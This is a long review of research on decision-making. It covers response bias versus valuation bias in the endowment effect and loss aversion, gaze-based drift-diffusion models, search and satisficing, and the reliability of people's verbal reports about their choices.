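The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. The usual explanation is a valuation bias, in which people count giving the item up as a loss and weigh losses more than gains. A rival explanation is a response bias, in which buyers and sellers both lean toward not trading. Either bias would lead to too few trades.

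In *The art of the deal*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both explanations with 64 people and scratch-off lottery tickets. Each ticket had a face value between ¥2 and ¥20 and paid a random whole amount from zero up to that value, so on average it was worth half its face value. Everyone began with ¥55 in cash and ten tickets worth a total of ¥55 on average. In one block, they decided whether to buy tickets at prices from ¥1 to ¥10. In another, they decided whether to sell, with the same 100 combinations of ticket and price. One of the 200 decisions, drawn at random, took effect.

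People accepted 40% of the offers to buy. If they had valued the tickets equally in both roles, they should have accepted about 60% of the offers to sell, but they accepted only 47%. The price at which they were equally likely to accept or refuse was ¥1.67 higher when they were selling. They were also slower to accept than to refuse, by 0.20 seconds as buyers and 0.10 seconds as sellers.

Sheng and colleagues treated both roles as a choice between a ticket and some money, so that buying and refusing to sell both count as choosing the ticket. They modelled the drift toward the ticket as

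v = d × (w × L − P) + c

where L is the ticket's average worth, P is the price, w is the weight that the person gives the ticket, d converts money into drift, and c is a constant. A valuation bias would make w larger for sellers. A response bias would put the buyer's starting point nearer to the money and the seller's nearer to the ticket.

The data showed both biases. The estimated weight was about 24% larger when people sold than when they bought, with a plausible range of 6% to 46%. On a scale from 0 (the money boundary) to 1 (the ticket boundary), the average starting point was 0.471 for buyers and 0.523 for sellers. Removing either bias made the model fit worse.

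The response bias was small. When the drift is zero, the starting point on this scale equals the chance of choosing the ticket, so the response bias alone would change that chance by about 5 percentage points. People ended up with the ticket in 40% of decisions as buyers and 53% as sellers, a gap of 13 points. The constant c could also differ between the roles. It makes the ticket more or less attractive at every price, but Sheng and colleagues don't count it as either kind of bias.

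They then fitted a logistic model to the choices alone, and it detected the valuation bias but no response bias. This is partly because their model represents a response bias as a minimum chance of choosing one option, however bad the offer. A shifted starting point doesn't set such a minimum, because a strong enough drift overwhelms it. The model also has a constant, which could absorb much of the effect of a shifted start on close choices. A fixed liking for the ticket and a leaning toward the response that secures it look almost the same in choices alone.

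An eye tracker recorded where people looked and how wide their pupils were. On average, sellers spent 52% of their time looking at the ticket and buyers spent 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. But people whose gaze shifted more toward the ticket when they sold tended to have a larger valuation bias. This shift was not clearly related to their response bias.

Sheng and colleagues also let the weight on the ticket in their model depend on where the person was looking. Buyers gave the ticket 79% as much weight while looking at the price as while looking at the ticket, and sellers gave it 76% as much. According to the model, sellers weigh the ticket about 61% more than buyers when each looks at what they stand to lose (the ticket for sellers, the price for buyers), but the difference disappears when each looks at what they stand to gain.

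People's pupils widened more when they accepted a trade than when they refused one, in both roles. Sheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign of the extra effort of overcoming a response bias, and report that the size of the effect was related to people's response bias but not their valuation bias. The evidence for that contrast is thin, because the two coefficients were 0.32 and 0.19, each with a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. The contrast for gaze was much clearer, with coefficients of 0.16 for the valuation bias and 0.03 for the response bias, and standard errors of 0.04.

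The estimates also suggest that people resist trading for different reasons. Thirty-nine of the 64 had both biases. Another 15 leaned against trading even though they gave the tickets *more* weight as buyers than as sellers, so their reluctance to trade would misrepresent how they valued the tickets. Sheng and colleagues sorted people by the sign of each estimate, even when it was close to zero, so some of the 15 may belong in another group.

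### Is loss aversion about losses?

Most people turn down a coin flip that would win them $11 or lose them $10. Economists usually attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A response bias toward rejecting gambles would also make people refuse the bet.

Clay, Clithero and colleagues (2017), in *Loss Aversion Reflects Information Accumulation, Not Bias*, concluded that the starting point does not contribute to loss aversion. They measured the loss aversion of 104 students with a series of lottery questions and divided them into three groups. The students then accepted or rejected 144 gambles. In each gamble the computer would turn over one, three or five cards from one of two decks, and each card won or lost ten points. The chance of a winning card was 55% in one deck and 45% in the other, and the students had to learn these chances from experience.

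The average drift was 0.28 in the most loss-averse group, 0.53 in the middle group and 0.50 in the least loss-averse group. The starting points were almost identical, at 0.47 or 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the boundaries did not differ clearly. Clay and colleagues inferred that loss-averse people take up information more slowly. But the traditional explanation, that they give losses more weight, also predicts a lower drift. The drift in this experiment ran toward accepting the gamble, and giving losses more weight makes a gamble less attractive.

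Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia (2020), in *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the starting point. They showed 49 people 200 gambles, each with an even chance of winning one amount, from $1 to $10, or losing another. People rejected 71.5% of the gambles. They took 1.30 seconds on average to reject a gamble and 1.72 seconds to accept one.

That difference in speed does not establish a response bias, because the rejected gambles may simply have been easier to judge. Suppose that the decision process starts midway between the two response boundaries, and that half of the gambles have a drift of 1 toward rejection while the other half have no drift. People would then reject 69% of the gambles. Rejections would take 0.85 time units on average and acceptances 0.95, because most acceptances would come from the gambles with no drift, which take longer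 to decide.

Zhao and colleagues therefore adjusted each response time for the amounts at stake. Rejections were still most common among the quickest responses and less common among slower ones. The choices of A from the off-centre start in the first table follow the same pattern. Of the models they fitted, only those with a shifted starting point reproduced this pattern in simulated data.

In a second experiment, 52 people saw mostly attractive gambles, with gains of $6 to $15 and losses of $1 to $10. Another 49 saw mostly unattractive ones, with the ranges swapped. The starting points in the table are on a scale from −1 (the boundary for rejecting) to +1 (the boundary for accepting). The last two rows show how much a standard measure of misfit rose when Zhao and colleagues removed one part of the model.

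| | First experiment | Mostly attractive gambles | Mostly unattractive gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles rejected | 71.5% | 50.9% | 88.9% |
| Average starting point | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.31 |
| Average weight on losses relative to gains | 1.88 | 2.11 | 1.03 |
| Extra misfit with a central start | 957 | 769 | 914 |
| Extra misfit with equal weights on gains and losses | 364 | 1,071 | 186 |

The response bias improved the fit more than the extra weight on losses did in two of the three groups, but not among people who saw attractive gambles. So which one matters more depends on the gambles people have been offered.

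Both groups in the second experiment saw 25 of the same gambles. The group used to attractive gambles accepted these 13% of the time, and the other group 35%. Yet acceptances were only 0.19 seconds slower than rejections in the first group, compared with 0.88 seconds in the second. Zhao and colleagues explain this with two opposite effects. The shared gambles were the worst that the first group saw, which lowered the drift toward accepting, but that group also leaned less toward rejection. A single parameter could not easily account for both the choices and the response times.

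The leaning toward rejection may be sensible, because someone who expects most offers to be bad saves time by starting close to "no". The pattern was already present in the first 25 gambles, before people had much experience of the experiment, and even the group with attractive gambles leaned slightly toward rejecting them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people bring the habit from everyday life.

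In an earlier experiment, Sheng and colleagues also found a mixture of both kinds of bias. According to the University of Pennsylvania, 94 people took part in two rounds of 100 gambles while a headset tracked their eyes and pupils. People who gave losses more weight also looked at them more.

The disagreement with Clay and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest. All three experiments found differences in drift. The starting point of 0.47 in the card game is also about the same as what Sheng and colleagues later reported as a response bias among lottery ticket buyers. Clay and colleagues' estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so their experiment could easily have missed a bias of that size.

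They also asked whether the starting point differs between more and less loss-averse people. They measured loss aversion by having people choose between a gamble and a sure amount. Zhao and colleagues point out that this choice has no obvious status quo, and they expect a weaker response bias there than when people accept or reject a gamble. If so, groups formed by this measure would differ mainly in how they weigh losses, so their drift should differ.

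Konovalov and Krajbich ranked people by how fast they turned down a coin flip. A response bias toward refusing could explain some of the ranking's agreement with estimates from choices, because such a bias makes refusals both faster and more frequent. In Zhao and colleagues' first experiment, the share of gambles that a person accepted had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the person's starting point and only −0.28 with the weight on losses.

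### When a third option changes the choice

Adding an option can change how people choose between the others. A shopper undecided between a cheap camera and a good one may come to favour the good one when the shop adds a third that costs as much as the good one but is slightly worse. Psychologists call such changes *context effects* and have proposed several models of them, which often predict the same choices.

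Evans, Holmes and Trueblood (2019), in *Response-time data provide critical constraints on dynamic models of multi-alternative, multi-attribute choice*, compared four such models on 12 experiments from six earlier papers. In all four, evidence for each option accumulates over time, but the models differ in what produces the context effect. In multi-alternative decision field theory, attention switches between attributes such as price and quality, and similar options suppress each other most. In the leaky competing accumulator, all options suppress each other, evidence fades, and disadvantages count more than advantages. In the multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator, evidence for each option grows at a constant rate set by comparisons between pairs of options. In the associative accumulation model, the available options influence which attributes come to mind.

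Earlier comparisons of the models relied mainly on choices and were largely inconclusive. Evans, Holmes and Trueblood found that response times were critical for telling the models apart, and that choices alone could not do so for some of the data sets.

A response bias should fade as people deliberate, whereas context effects seem to grow. In an experiment, *Deviations of rational choice* gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at unfamiliar products, after which they had to choose immediately. People with less time showed weaker context effects than those with the full 8 seconds. This counts against the idea that context effects come from a preference people have before they consider the options. It does not show that comparing the options gradually creates the effects, because people may just need several seconds to take in unfamiliar products.

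### Early looking that resembles a response bias

In the basic model, the drift is constant from the moment the options appear, but people read one thing at a time. Suppose someone whose starting point is central looks first at an attractive feature of A, which produces a drift of 2 for the first 0.2 time units. This moves the evidence toward A by about 0.4. If the drift is zero from then on, the data will look much like those from a starting point of 0.4, even though the person didn't favor either option before reading.

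In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) studied decisions about sharing money. Sixty people accepted or rejected proposed payments to themselves and a stranger. If they rejected a proposal, both people would receive $50. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, they looked more at their own payment during the first 0.3 seconds. Simulations suggested that the effect of this early look could appear as a selfish response bias in a model that leaves out attention.

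Teoh and colleagues then compared two models on data they had not used for fitting. A model with a response bias but no gaze data predicted poorly how each person's generosity would change under time pressure, with a correlation of 0.22. A model that used gaze reached 0.48, with or without a bias toward selfish or generous responses. But adding the bias slightly improved its predictions of how generous people were under time pressure, so early looking may not explain everything.

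Researchers can distinguish a response bias from a tendency to look at one amount first without using an eye tracker. A response bias exists before the person has read anything, so it cannot depend on the amounts on offer. Cho, Teoh and Hutcherson (2020), in *Biased or motivated?*, simulated choices with and without a true response bias and fitted two models to them. In one model the starting point was fixed, and in the other it could vary with the amounts. Both models fitted equally well when the simulated people had a true response bias, but the flexible model fitted better when they only looked at one amount first. It also fitted better in data from 60 real people.

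Sheng and colleagues tested whether the first look could explain the starting points they estimated for buyers and sellers of lottery tickets. Both groups usually looked at the price first, buyers more often than sellers, which could have moved the estimates in the observed direction. But the first look accounted for little of what the starting point explained. Zhao and colleagues recorded only choices and response times, so they could not check whether a habit of looking at the possible loss first explained part of the leaning toward rejection they found.

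### Boundaries that narrow over time

The basic model also assumes that people require the same amount of evidence however long they have been thinking, but they may settle for less as time passes. Palestro, Weichart and colleagues (2018) argue from behavioural data in *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds* that some tasks lead people to do this. Teoh and colleagues allowed for it in their model of how people share money.

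Narrowing boundaries can make one response slower than the other without any response bias. With a central start and a constant drift v, the log-odds of choosing A are 2bv, where b is the boundary at the moment of choice. If the drift is 0.42 and the boundary falls from 1 to 0.5, the share choosing A falls from 70% among the earliest responses to 60% among those made when the boundary reaches 0.5. Choices of A are therefore faster on average than choices of B. An analyst who assumed fixed boundaries could mistake this for a starting point closer to A.

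Drift that varies from one occasion to the next has a similar effect, as in the mixture of easy and difficult gambles above. Adjusting for the amounts at stake removes only the variation due to those amounts. If people's taste for risk also changes during the experiment, their less common response to the same gamble will still tend to be slower.

Comparing response times across offers can help separate these explanations. With narrowing boundaries or a varying drift, the less common response to an offer is the slower one. A response bias, meaning a starting point near "reject", makes rejections faster for every offer, including those that people usually accept. Attractive offers are therefore the most informative, because rejections of them should be quick under a response bias and slow under the other two explanations.

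The group that saw attractive gambles in Zhao and colleagues' second experiment comes close to such a test. These participants accepted about half of the gambles, so neither response was generally rarer. Their rejections were still faster than their acceptances after adjustment for the amounts. This supports a response bias, though less firmly than the same result would for gambles that nearly everyone accepts.

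### Models that fit the same data

The drift-diffusion model is one of several that describe both choices and response times. Teodorescu and Usher (2014), in *Disentangling Decision Models*, point out that most of these models fit existing data but differ in how the options compete. In some, separate accumulators race, as in the rival model that Echenique and colleagues tried. In others, evidence for one option counts against the rest, or the accumulators suppress each other. A good fit of the drift-diffusion model therefore does not establish that people accumulate a single total, or that the total's starting point corresponds to anything in their minds.

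Conclusions about bias may still hold when the model changes. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* describes a blind test in which 17 teams of researchers analysed the same 14 data sets. Each data set contained two conditions, and the teams had to work out what the organisers had changed between them, such as task difficulty, people's caution or their response bias. They could use any method. Their choice of method affected their conclusions, but these were broadly similar. Many simple methods were as accurate as complex ones. The organisers could judge accuracy because they knew what they had changed, but nobody has that knowledge about a person's reasons for refusing a gamble.

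An experiment may also contain too little information to separate the parameters of even the correct model. Researchers can check this by simulating data with known parameters and seeing whether fitting the model to those data recovers them. Zhao and colleagues recovered their parameters adequately. In *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines*, a 2025 study of anxious people, the correlations between true and recovered values were only 0.06 to 0.5 for the starting point and the boundary, probably because the fitting procedure let errors in one parameter offset errors in another. The researchers judged the results unreliable and did not interpret them, even though the model with all of these parameters had fitted their data best.

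## Eye movements and the information people look at

Response times show how long a person took to choose, but not what they read while choosing. Records of what they looked at supply some of that information. Psychologists have often collected such records with information boards. In the computer version, called MouseLab, boxes on the screen cover the facts about each option, and people open a box by moving the mouse onto it. The computer logs which boxes they opened, in what order and for how long. According to *How information availability interacts with visual attention during judgment and decision tasks* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), researchers adopted eye trackers as soon as they could afford them, but kept the basic design of their experiments.

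An eye tracker estimates, many times a second, where on the screen a person is looking. Software groups these readings into *fixations*, periods when the gaze rests in one place. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drew a rectangle around each feature of a mobile phone contract and added up the fixations inside it.

Eye tracking and information boards can produce different behaviour. Eum (2022) compared ordinary choices with choices in which the screen hid whichever item the person was not looking at. Hiding the item slowed people down considerably and roughly doubled the influence of looking on their choices. An information board hides everything except the open box, so it may exaggerate that influence too.

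### The attentional drift-diffusion model

In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) added gaze to the drift-diffusion model. In their *attentional drift-diffusion model*, the drift toward A depends on where the person is looking:

while looking at A: drift = d × (A − θB)

while looking at B: drift = d × (θA − B)

A and B are the values of the two items, and d converts value into drift. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an item keeps while the person looks at the other one. Gaze has no effect if θ is 1, and the person ignores the item they are not looking at if θ is 0.

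Let s be A's share of the looking time minus B's. Averaging the two drifts gives

average drift = d × [(1 + θ)/2 × (A − B) + (1 − θ)/2 × s × (A + B)]

The first term reflects preference. The second reflects looking, and it grows with the total value of the items.

Suppose a shop puts A at eye level, so A gets 60% of the looking time and s is 0.2. A and B are both worth 5, and θ is 0.3. The first term is zero and the second is 0.35 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.7. If people looked at both items equally, A would have to be worth about 1.1 (0.7/0.65) more than B to produce the same average drift. With Krajbich and colleagues' estimates of d and the noise, people would choose A about 67% of the time.

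An analyst who saw only these choices would mistake the effect of shelf placement for a preference for A. Response times would hardly help, because the average drift would be the same if people did prefer A. With a gaze record and a good estimate of θ, the analyst could subtract the second term. If θ were 0.52, the same looking would be equivalent to a difference in value of only 0.63.

### Looking and choosing snacks

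Both values of θ come from the experiment for which Krajbich and colleagues built the model. Thirty-nine students who had not eaten for three hours rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10. Each then made 100 choices between two snacks they had rated zero or higher, and ate the snack they had picked in one of those choices. An eye tracker recorded where they were looking 50 times a second.

The model fitted the pooled data best with a θ of 0.3, and clearly worse with θ fixed at 0 or 1. When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39 students. The related model that Sheng and colleagues fitted to lottery ticket trades implied a weaker effect of gaze.

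Krajbich and colleagues fitted the pooled model to the even-numbered choices and checked it against the odd-numbered ones. For a given difference in ratings, students were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at for longer, and also the one they had looked at last. They looked at the left-hand snack first 74% of the time. Students who looked left first more often tended to choose the left-hand snack more often, with a correlation of 0.38.

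Students were no more likely to look first at the snack they had rated higher. Between the first and last looks of each choice, they also did not look noticeably longer at snacks they liked more. This makes it less likely that gaze simply followed preference. But the experimenters did not control where the students looked, and they stress that their data alone cannot establish that looking causes choosing.

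They did simulate one model with the opposite direction of causation, in which people look longer at an item when the evidence already favours it. The model could reproduce the link between looking time and choice, but only by generating more separate looks than the students made. That counts against this version of the idea, but other versions might fit the data better.

### Experiments that control where people look

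A better test is to make people look at one option more and see whether they choose it more. Bhatnagar and Orquin (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, pooled studies that did this for choices between two options. If this had no effect, people would choose the option they were made to look at more 50% of the time.

| What the experimenters controlled | Share choosing the favoured option | 95% confidence interval |
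|---|---|---|
| How long people saw each option | 54.1% | 52.3% to 56.0% |
| Which option they looked at last | 53.2% | 51.8% to 54.7% |
| Which option they looked at first | 50.7% | 49.7% to 51.6% |

So looking has a small effect on choice, and the estimates fall slightly after a correction for publication bias. In the shelf example, the model with a θ of 0.3 predicted 67%. The same split in looking time would produce only 54.1% if θ were about 0.84, meaning that people discount the item they are not looking at by 16% instead of 70%. The comparison is rough because the pooled studies used different items and different amounts of extra looking.

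One reason for the gap may be that people often look at an option because they have already chosen it. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) reanalysed data from six snack-choice studies, including the original one, to test two predictions of the attentional model that Krajbich had helped to develop.

The first prediction follows from the term A + B. Looking should matter more when both snacks are very appealing, so the last look should predict the choice better for those pairs. In the four data sets that allowed this test, it predicted the choice no better for those pairs, and in some it did worse.

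The model's second prediction is that when people choose the snack they had rated lower, the chosen snack's lead in looking time should be larger than when they choose the one they had rated higher, because extra looking probably helped the lower-rated snack win. None of the seven data sets showed a clear difference.

Zylberberg and colleagues then tried a model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. In this model, people decide on a snack, move their eyes to it, and press the key a moment later. The model reproduces the tendency to choose the snack looked at last. It also implies that people's eyes should still be moving to the chosen snack just after they press the key, and most participants did look at it more in the 0.2 seconds after the key press than in the 0.2 seconds before it.

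This model underestimates how closely total looking time is related to choice. It also cannot explain why, in choices with only two or three looks, a longer first look made people more likely to choose the snack they saw first. Combining the two models did not solve the problem, because the combined model still predicted a larger lead in looking time for choices that went against the ratings.

The second test also relies on the ratings being accurate. Someone who rated a snack carelessly may have preferred it to the higher-rated one they turned down. Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could hide the predicted difference, although the attentional model still did not fit the data when they added random changes in value.

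*Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, a study of choices between gambles, raises a similar difficulty for the attentional model. The more often people looked at a gamble's prize or probability, the more likely they were to choose that gamble, but looks at large numbers predicted the choice no better than looks at small ones. If gaze multiplied value, looks at larger numbers should have predicted the choice better.

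Choices between disliked options could distinguish the two explanations. If looking amplifies value, people should be less likely to choose an unpleasant option the longer they look at it. If people look at what they have already chosen, they should look longer at the option they dislike less. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (2021), Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths cite studies that support amplification. But Eum (2026) points to an experiment by Brandstätter and Körner in which people tended to choose the lottery they had looked at last, even when the last outcome they looked at was a loss.

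The dispute affects how an analyst should correct for gaze. Suppose someone takes two seconds to choose A. They divide the first 1.7 seconds equally between two items worth about 5 each, settle on A, and look at it for the last 0.3 seconds. Then s is 0.15. An analyst who used the attentional model with a θ of 0.3 would attribute a difference in value of about 0.8 to looking. Subtracting that difference would remove part of a real preference, because the extra looking had no effect on the choice.

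Dropping the last part of each gaze record would reduce this error but not eliminate it, because nobody knows exactly when a person made up their mind, and value can also attract gaze before the decision. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* found that the value of pictures affected where monkeys looked. The monkeys were also more likely to choose a picture if they had looked at it, after adjustment for its value.

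If looking does cause choosing, it could do so without changing how much people want something. Callaway and colleagues model gaze as a way of gathering information. In their model, people initially underestimate how good the items are, and looking at an item moves their estimate closer to its true value. An item at eye level then has an advantage because people know more about it. Giving them more time with the other item would correct the choice without changing their tastes. However, this model also fails both of Zylberberg and colleagues' tests.

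### The order in which people compare options

The order in which people look at options can help to explain the context effects described earlier, but total looking time leaves it out. In the *attraction effect*, a shopper comes to favour a good camera when the shop adds a slightly worse one at the same price. In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when a new one makes it the middle choice. In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes choices mainly from the one it resembles.

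The shopper might work out the overall worth of each camera in turn, or might compare two cameras on price, then perhaps two on quality. These processes can lead to the same choice, but they should produce different eye movements. The shopper would look from a camera's price to its quality when judging it as a whole, and from one camera's price to another's when comparing them on price.

*In the attraction, compromise, and similarity effects, alternatives are repeatedly compared* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2014) reports the second pattern. Noguchi and Stewart later built it into a model of choice, *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (2018), along with evidence that people look more often at similar options. In this model, the shopper keeps comparing the good camera with its slightly worse version. The good camera wins each comparison on quality, and these wins also count in its favour against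 the cheap camera. The shopper can therefore come to favour the good camera without caring more about quality.

Noguchi and Stewart's model accounts for people's choices about as well as multi-alternative decision field theory and the multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator, two of the models that Evans, Holmes and Trueblood compared. The choice data therefore give little reason to prefer it. Its advantage is that its steps match people's eye movements, but it was designed to match them, so the match is not an independent test of the model.

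Changing the layout is a more demanding test. Trueblood and colleagues (2023), in *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects*, note that rearranging the options on the screen can remove or even reverse context effects. They explain this by changes in which options people compare. In their simulations, all three effects arise when people spend more time comparing similar options. If the third camera had only given the shopper a stronger taste for quality, moving it to another part of the screen should not undo the effect.

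### Options that people never consider

People sometimes choose without seeing all the options. Suppose someone always prefers the second item on a list but reads that far only 40% of the time. They choose the first item the other 60% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give the first item a utility 0.41 higher than the second. A gaze record would show that they chose the second item whenever they saw both.

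Caplin and Dean point out that any pattern of final choices is consistent with someone who searches through the options in an unknown order and stops early, so final choices alone cannot show whether a person is doing this. They therefore record how the person's provisional choice changes during the search. A person may end up with an option only because they never saw a better one, but switching from one option to another shows that they prefer the new one.

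Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, used this idea to separate failures to look from errors of judgement. They had 76 students choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, so they knew which option was best. Each amount was written in words as an arithmetic problem with three or seven additions and subtractions. The students could change their selection at any time during two minutes. Only their selection at a random moment counted, which gave them a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option.

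If the students checked every option but sometimes miscalculated, their errors would have to be very large to explain their choices. With 40 long problems, the estimated errors had a standard deviation of $7.25, although the average option was worth only about $4. Even errors of this size would not have made the students miss the best option as often as they did:

| Options on the list | Operations in each sum | Rounds in which students missed the best option | Predicted from miscalculation alone |
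|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | 8% |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | 32% |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | 25% |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | 44% |

Large errors should also have led students to switch often from a better option to a worse one, but students rarely did this. Caplin and colleagues identified 68 students whose switches went to better options clearly more often than chance would predict. When choosing among 40 long problems, this group found the best option in 23% of rounds, yet 86% of their selections were consistent with always switching to a better option. Most of the loss therefore came from options they had not examined.

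The order of selections also showed that about half of the 76 students tended to work from the top of the screen to the bottom. These students found the best option less often when it was further down, while position made no clear difference for the others. An analyst who ignored the search order would conclude that the first group liked options near the top, although they were choosing among sums of money.

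The method does not detect options that someone examined but never selected, which an eye tracker might. It also changes behaviour by giving people less reason to keep searching, since an earlier selection may be the one that counts. Students missed the best option in 43.6% of rounds under this method, compared with 39.5% in an ordinary task with the same time limit and 33.7% with no limit.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) used eye tracking to study people choosing under time pressure. They found that people were good at picking the best of the options they had seen. People looked more often at certain parts of the display, which made them more likely to choose the items there. At first, the value of the items did not affect where people looked, so not looking at an item did not mean they disliked it.

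Stopping early can be reasonable, since checking every option takes effort. Caplin and colleagues found that students usually stopped once they found an option above a certain value. With ten options, this threshold was about $9.50 for short problems and $6.40 for long ones. It makes sense to settle for less when checking is harder. But with 40 options, the threshold for short problems rose to about $15.50, whereas in their model of optimal search it should not depend on the number of options. They suggest that people may be following a rule of thumb that works well enough elsewhere.

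Ignoring a feature of an option can also reflect a preference, as when someone skips the price because it does not matter to them. On this basis, Jiang and colleagues treat longer attention to a feature of a phone contract as a sign that the person cares more about it. In their experiment with 30 people, adding attention and response times to the choices gave a better model of people's preferences. But someone may also look longer at a feature because it is in large type or hard to understand, and the method would then overestimate how much they care about it.

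## What people say about their choices

A gaze record can show that someone looked at the price of a phone contract for a long time, but not whether the price worried them or was just hard to understand. Researchers can ask the person, but how informative the answer is depends on when they ask and exactly what they ask.

People give think-aloud reports while they are still deciding. They give explanations afterwards, in reply to a question such as "Why did you pick that one?" They also give ratings afterwards, but as numbers, such as how much the price mattered on a scale from 0 to 100. People who think aloud only have to speak, while those explaining a choice have to remember it or work out what must have happened, and those giving a rating usually have to sum up many choices at once. The short reasons that some researchers collect with each choice to train AI systems count as explanations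 here, even if people type them within seconds.

### When speech reflects the decision

Psychologists long distrusted all verbal reports as "introspection". Ericsson and Simon (1980) objected in *Verbal Reports as Data* that nobody should accept or reject a report without a theory of how people produce it. In their theory, people can report what they are attending to. Short-term memory holds this information for a few seconds and has room for perhaps four familiar items at a time.

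Recognising something, retrieving a fact and carrying out a well-practised routine leave no intermediate steps in short-term memory, so people have nothing to report about them. For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report getting 315 along the way, but not how they know that 3 and 4 make 7.

If a thought is already in words, saying it aloud should change nothing. Describing a mental image takes extra effort and may slow people down. Asking for reasons is riskier, because people have to attend to things they would otherwise ignore, which can change the decision. A shopper comparing cameras who mutters "four hundred, and that one's lighter" is probably choosing as usual. If the shopper has to justify every step, they may become more likely to choose a camera whose advantages are easy to put into words.

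*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether thinking aloud changes performance on arithmetic puzzles. The researchers asked 640 people to think aloud while combining four numbers to make 24, and had another 60 work without that instruction. On the same puzzles, the talkers solved 49% and the others 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The talkers took 125 seconds on average and the others 118. The same puzzles were hard for both groups, which suggests that thinking aloud did not change how people approached them.

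Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best, which found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour, and an older study by Russo and colleagues, which suggests that it does. People's own words may sway them more easily when they choose between two snacks than when they solve an arithmetic puzzle, which has a right answer that talking can't change. Even if talking only slows people down, it is a problem for anyone who also wants to use response times, because an analyst fitting the drift-diffusion model to the talkers' times could mistake the extra seconds for caution.

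Ericsson and Simon recommend asking people about one particular decision immediately after they make it, without suggesting an answer. Suppose a researcher thinks that someone solved a problem by first aiming for an intermediate goal. If the researcher asks "Did you aim for this?", a "yes" is weak evidence, because the person could say it without remembering anything. The evidence is much stronger if the person names the goal without being prompted.

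They also distinguish incomplete reports from wrong ones, and quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a think-aloud record "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". People leave thoughts out because they forget them or stop talking when a task gets difficult. So a thought's absence from a report proves little, but any thought someone voiced still needs explaining.

### Explanations that miss the cause

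The case against verbal reports comes mainly from studies that asked people to explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

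Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. They might say they chose a pair of stockings for its knit or sheerness, but not for its place on a table, because that doesn't sound like a reason for liking stockings. Such guesses are often correct, because plausible causes are often the real ones. Since the theory allows for correct guesses, it is harder to refute than a claim that people are always wrong about themselves.

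It implies, testably, that outsiders should be able to guess a person's reasons about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a file on a job applicant and judge her intelligence, likeability, sympathy for others and flexibility. They varied five facts in the file, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Comparing the groups showed how much each fact affected each judgement. The readers then said how much they thought each fact had affected them, and other people who had never seen the file guessed how much each fact would affect a reader.

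For intelligence, the readers' answers correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' were about as low. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the low ones are imprecise. The close match between the readers' and outsiders' answers is more informative. The correlations between the two groups ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, whether their answers were right or wrong.

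People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect. In another of the studies, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had made the passage more moving.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a factor can matter without being the main cause of a choice. Suppose 40% of shoppers chose the rightmost pair, but only 25% would have done so if position had no effect. Then 25 of every 40 who chose it might have done so anyway, and they would be right to say that position made no difference. The other 15 would be wrong to say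 so, and no shopper could tell from a single choice which group they were in.

In their reply, Ericsson and Simon similarly object that nobody can remember a difference between two groups, because no member of either group experienced it. They add that many of the questions came too late, asked about imaginary situations, or gave enough background for people to answer without consulting their memory. According to their theory, people will guess when asked such questions.

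That reply defends think-aloud reports but also limits what they can reveal. If people never attended to the position of the stockings as a reason, they would not have mentioned it while thinking aloud either. Both theories therefore imply that asking people is a poor way to discover an influence they did not notice, and many of the frames in this field, such as the order of a list, go unnoticed.

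### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives a false explanation for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

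People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when everything they said later is counted. The faces in half of the sets looked quite different from each other, but this made no clear difference to how many swaps people noticed. Johansson and colleagues named this failure to notice the swaps *choice blindness*.

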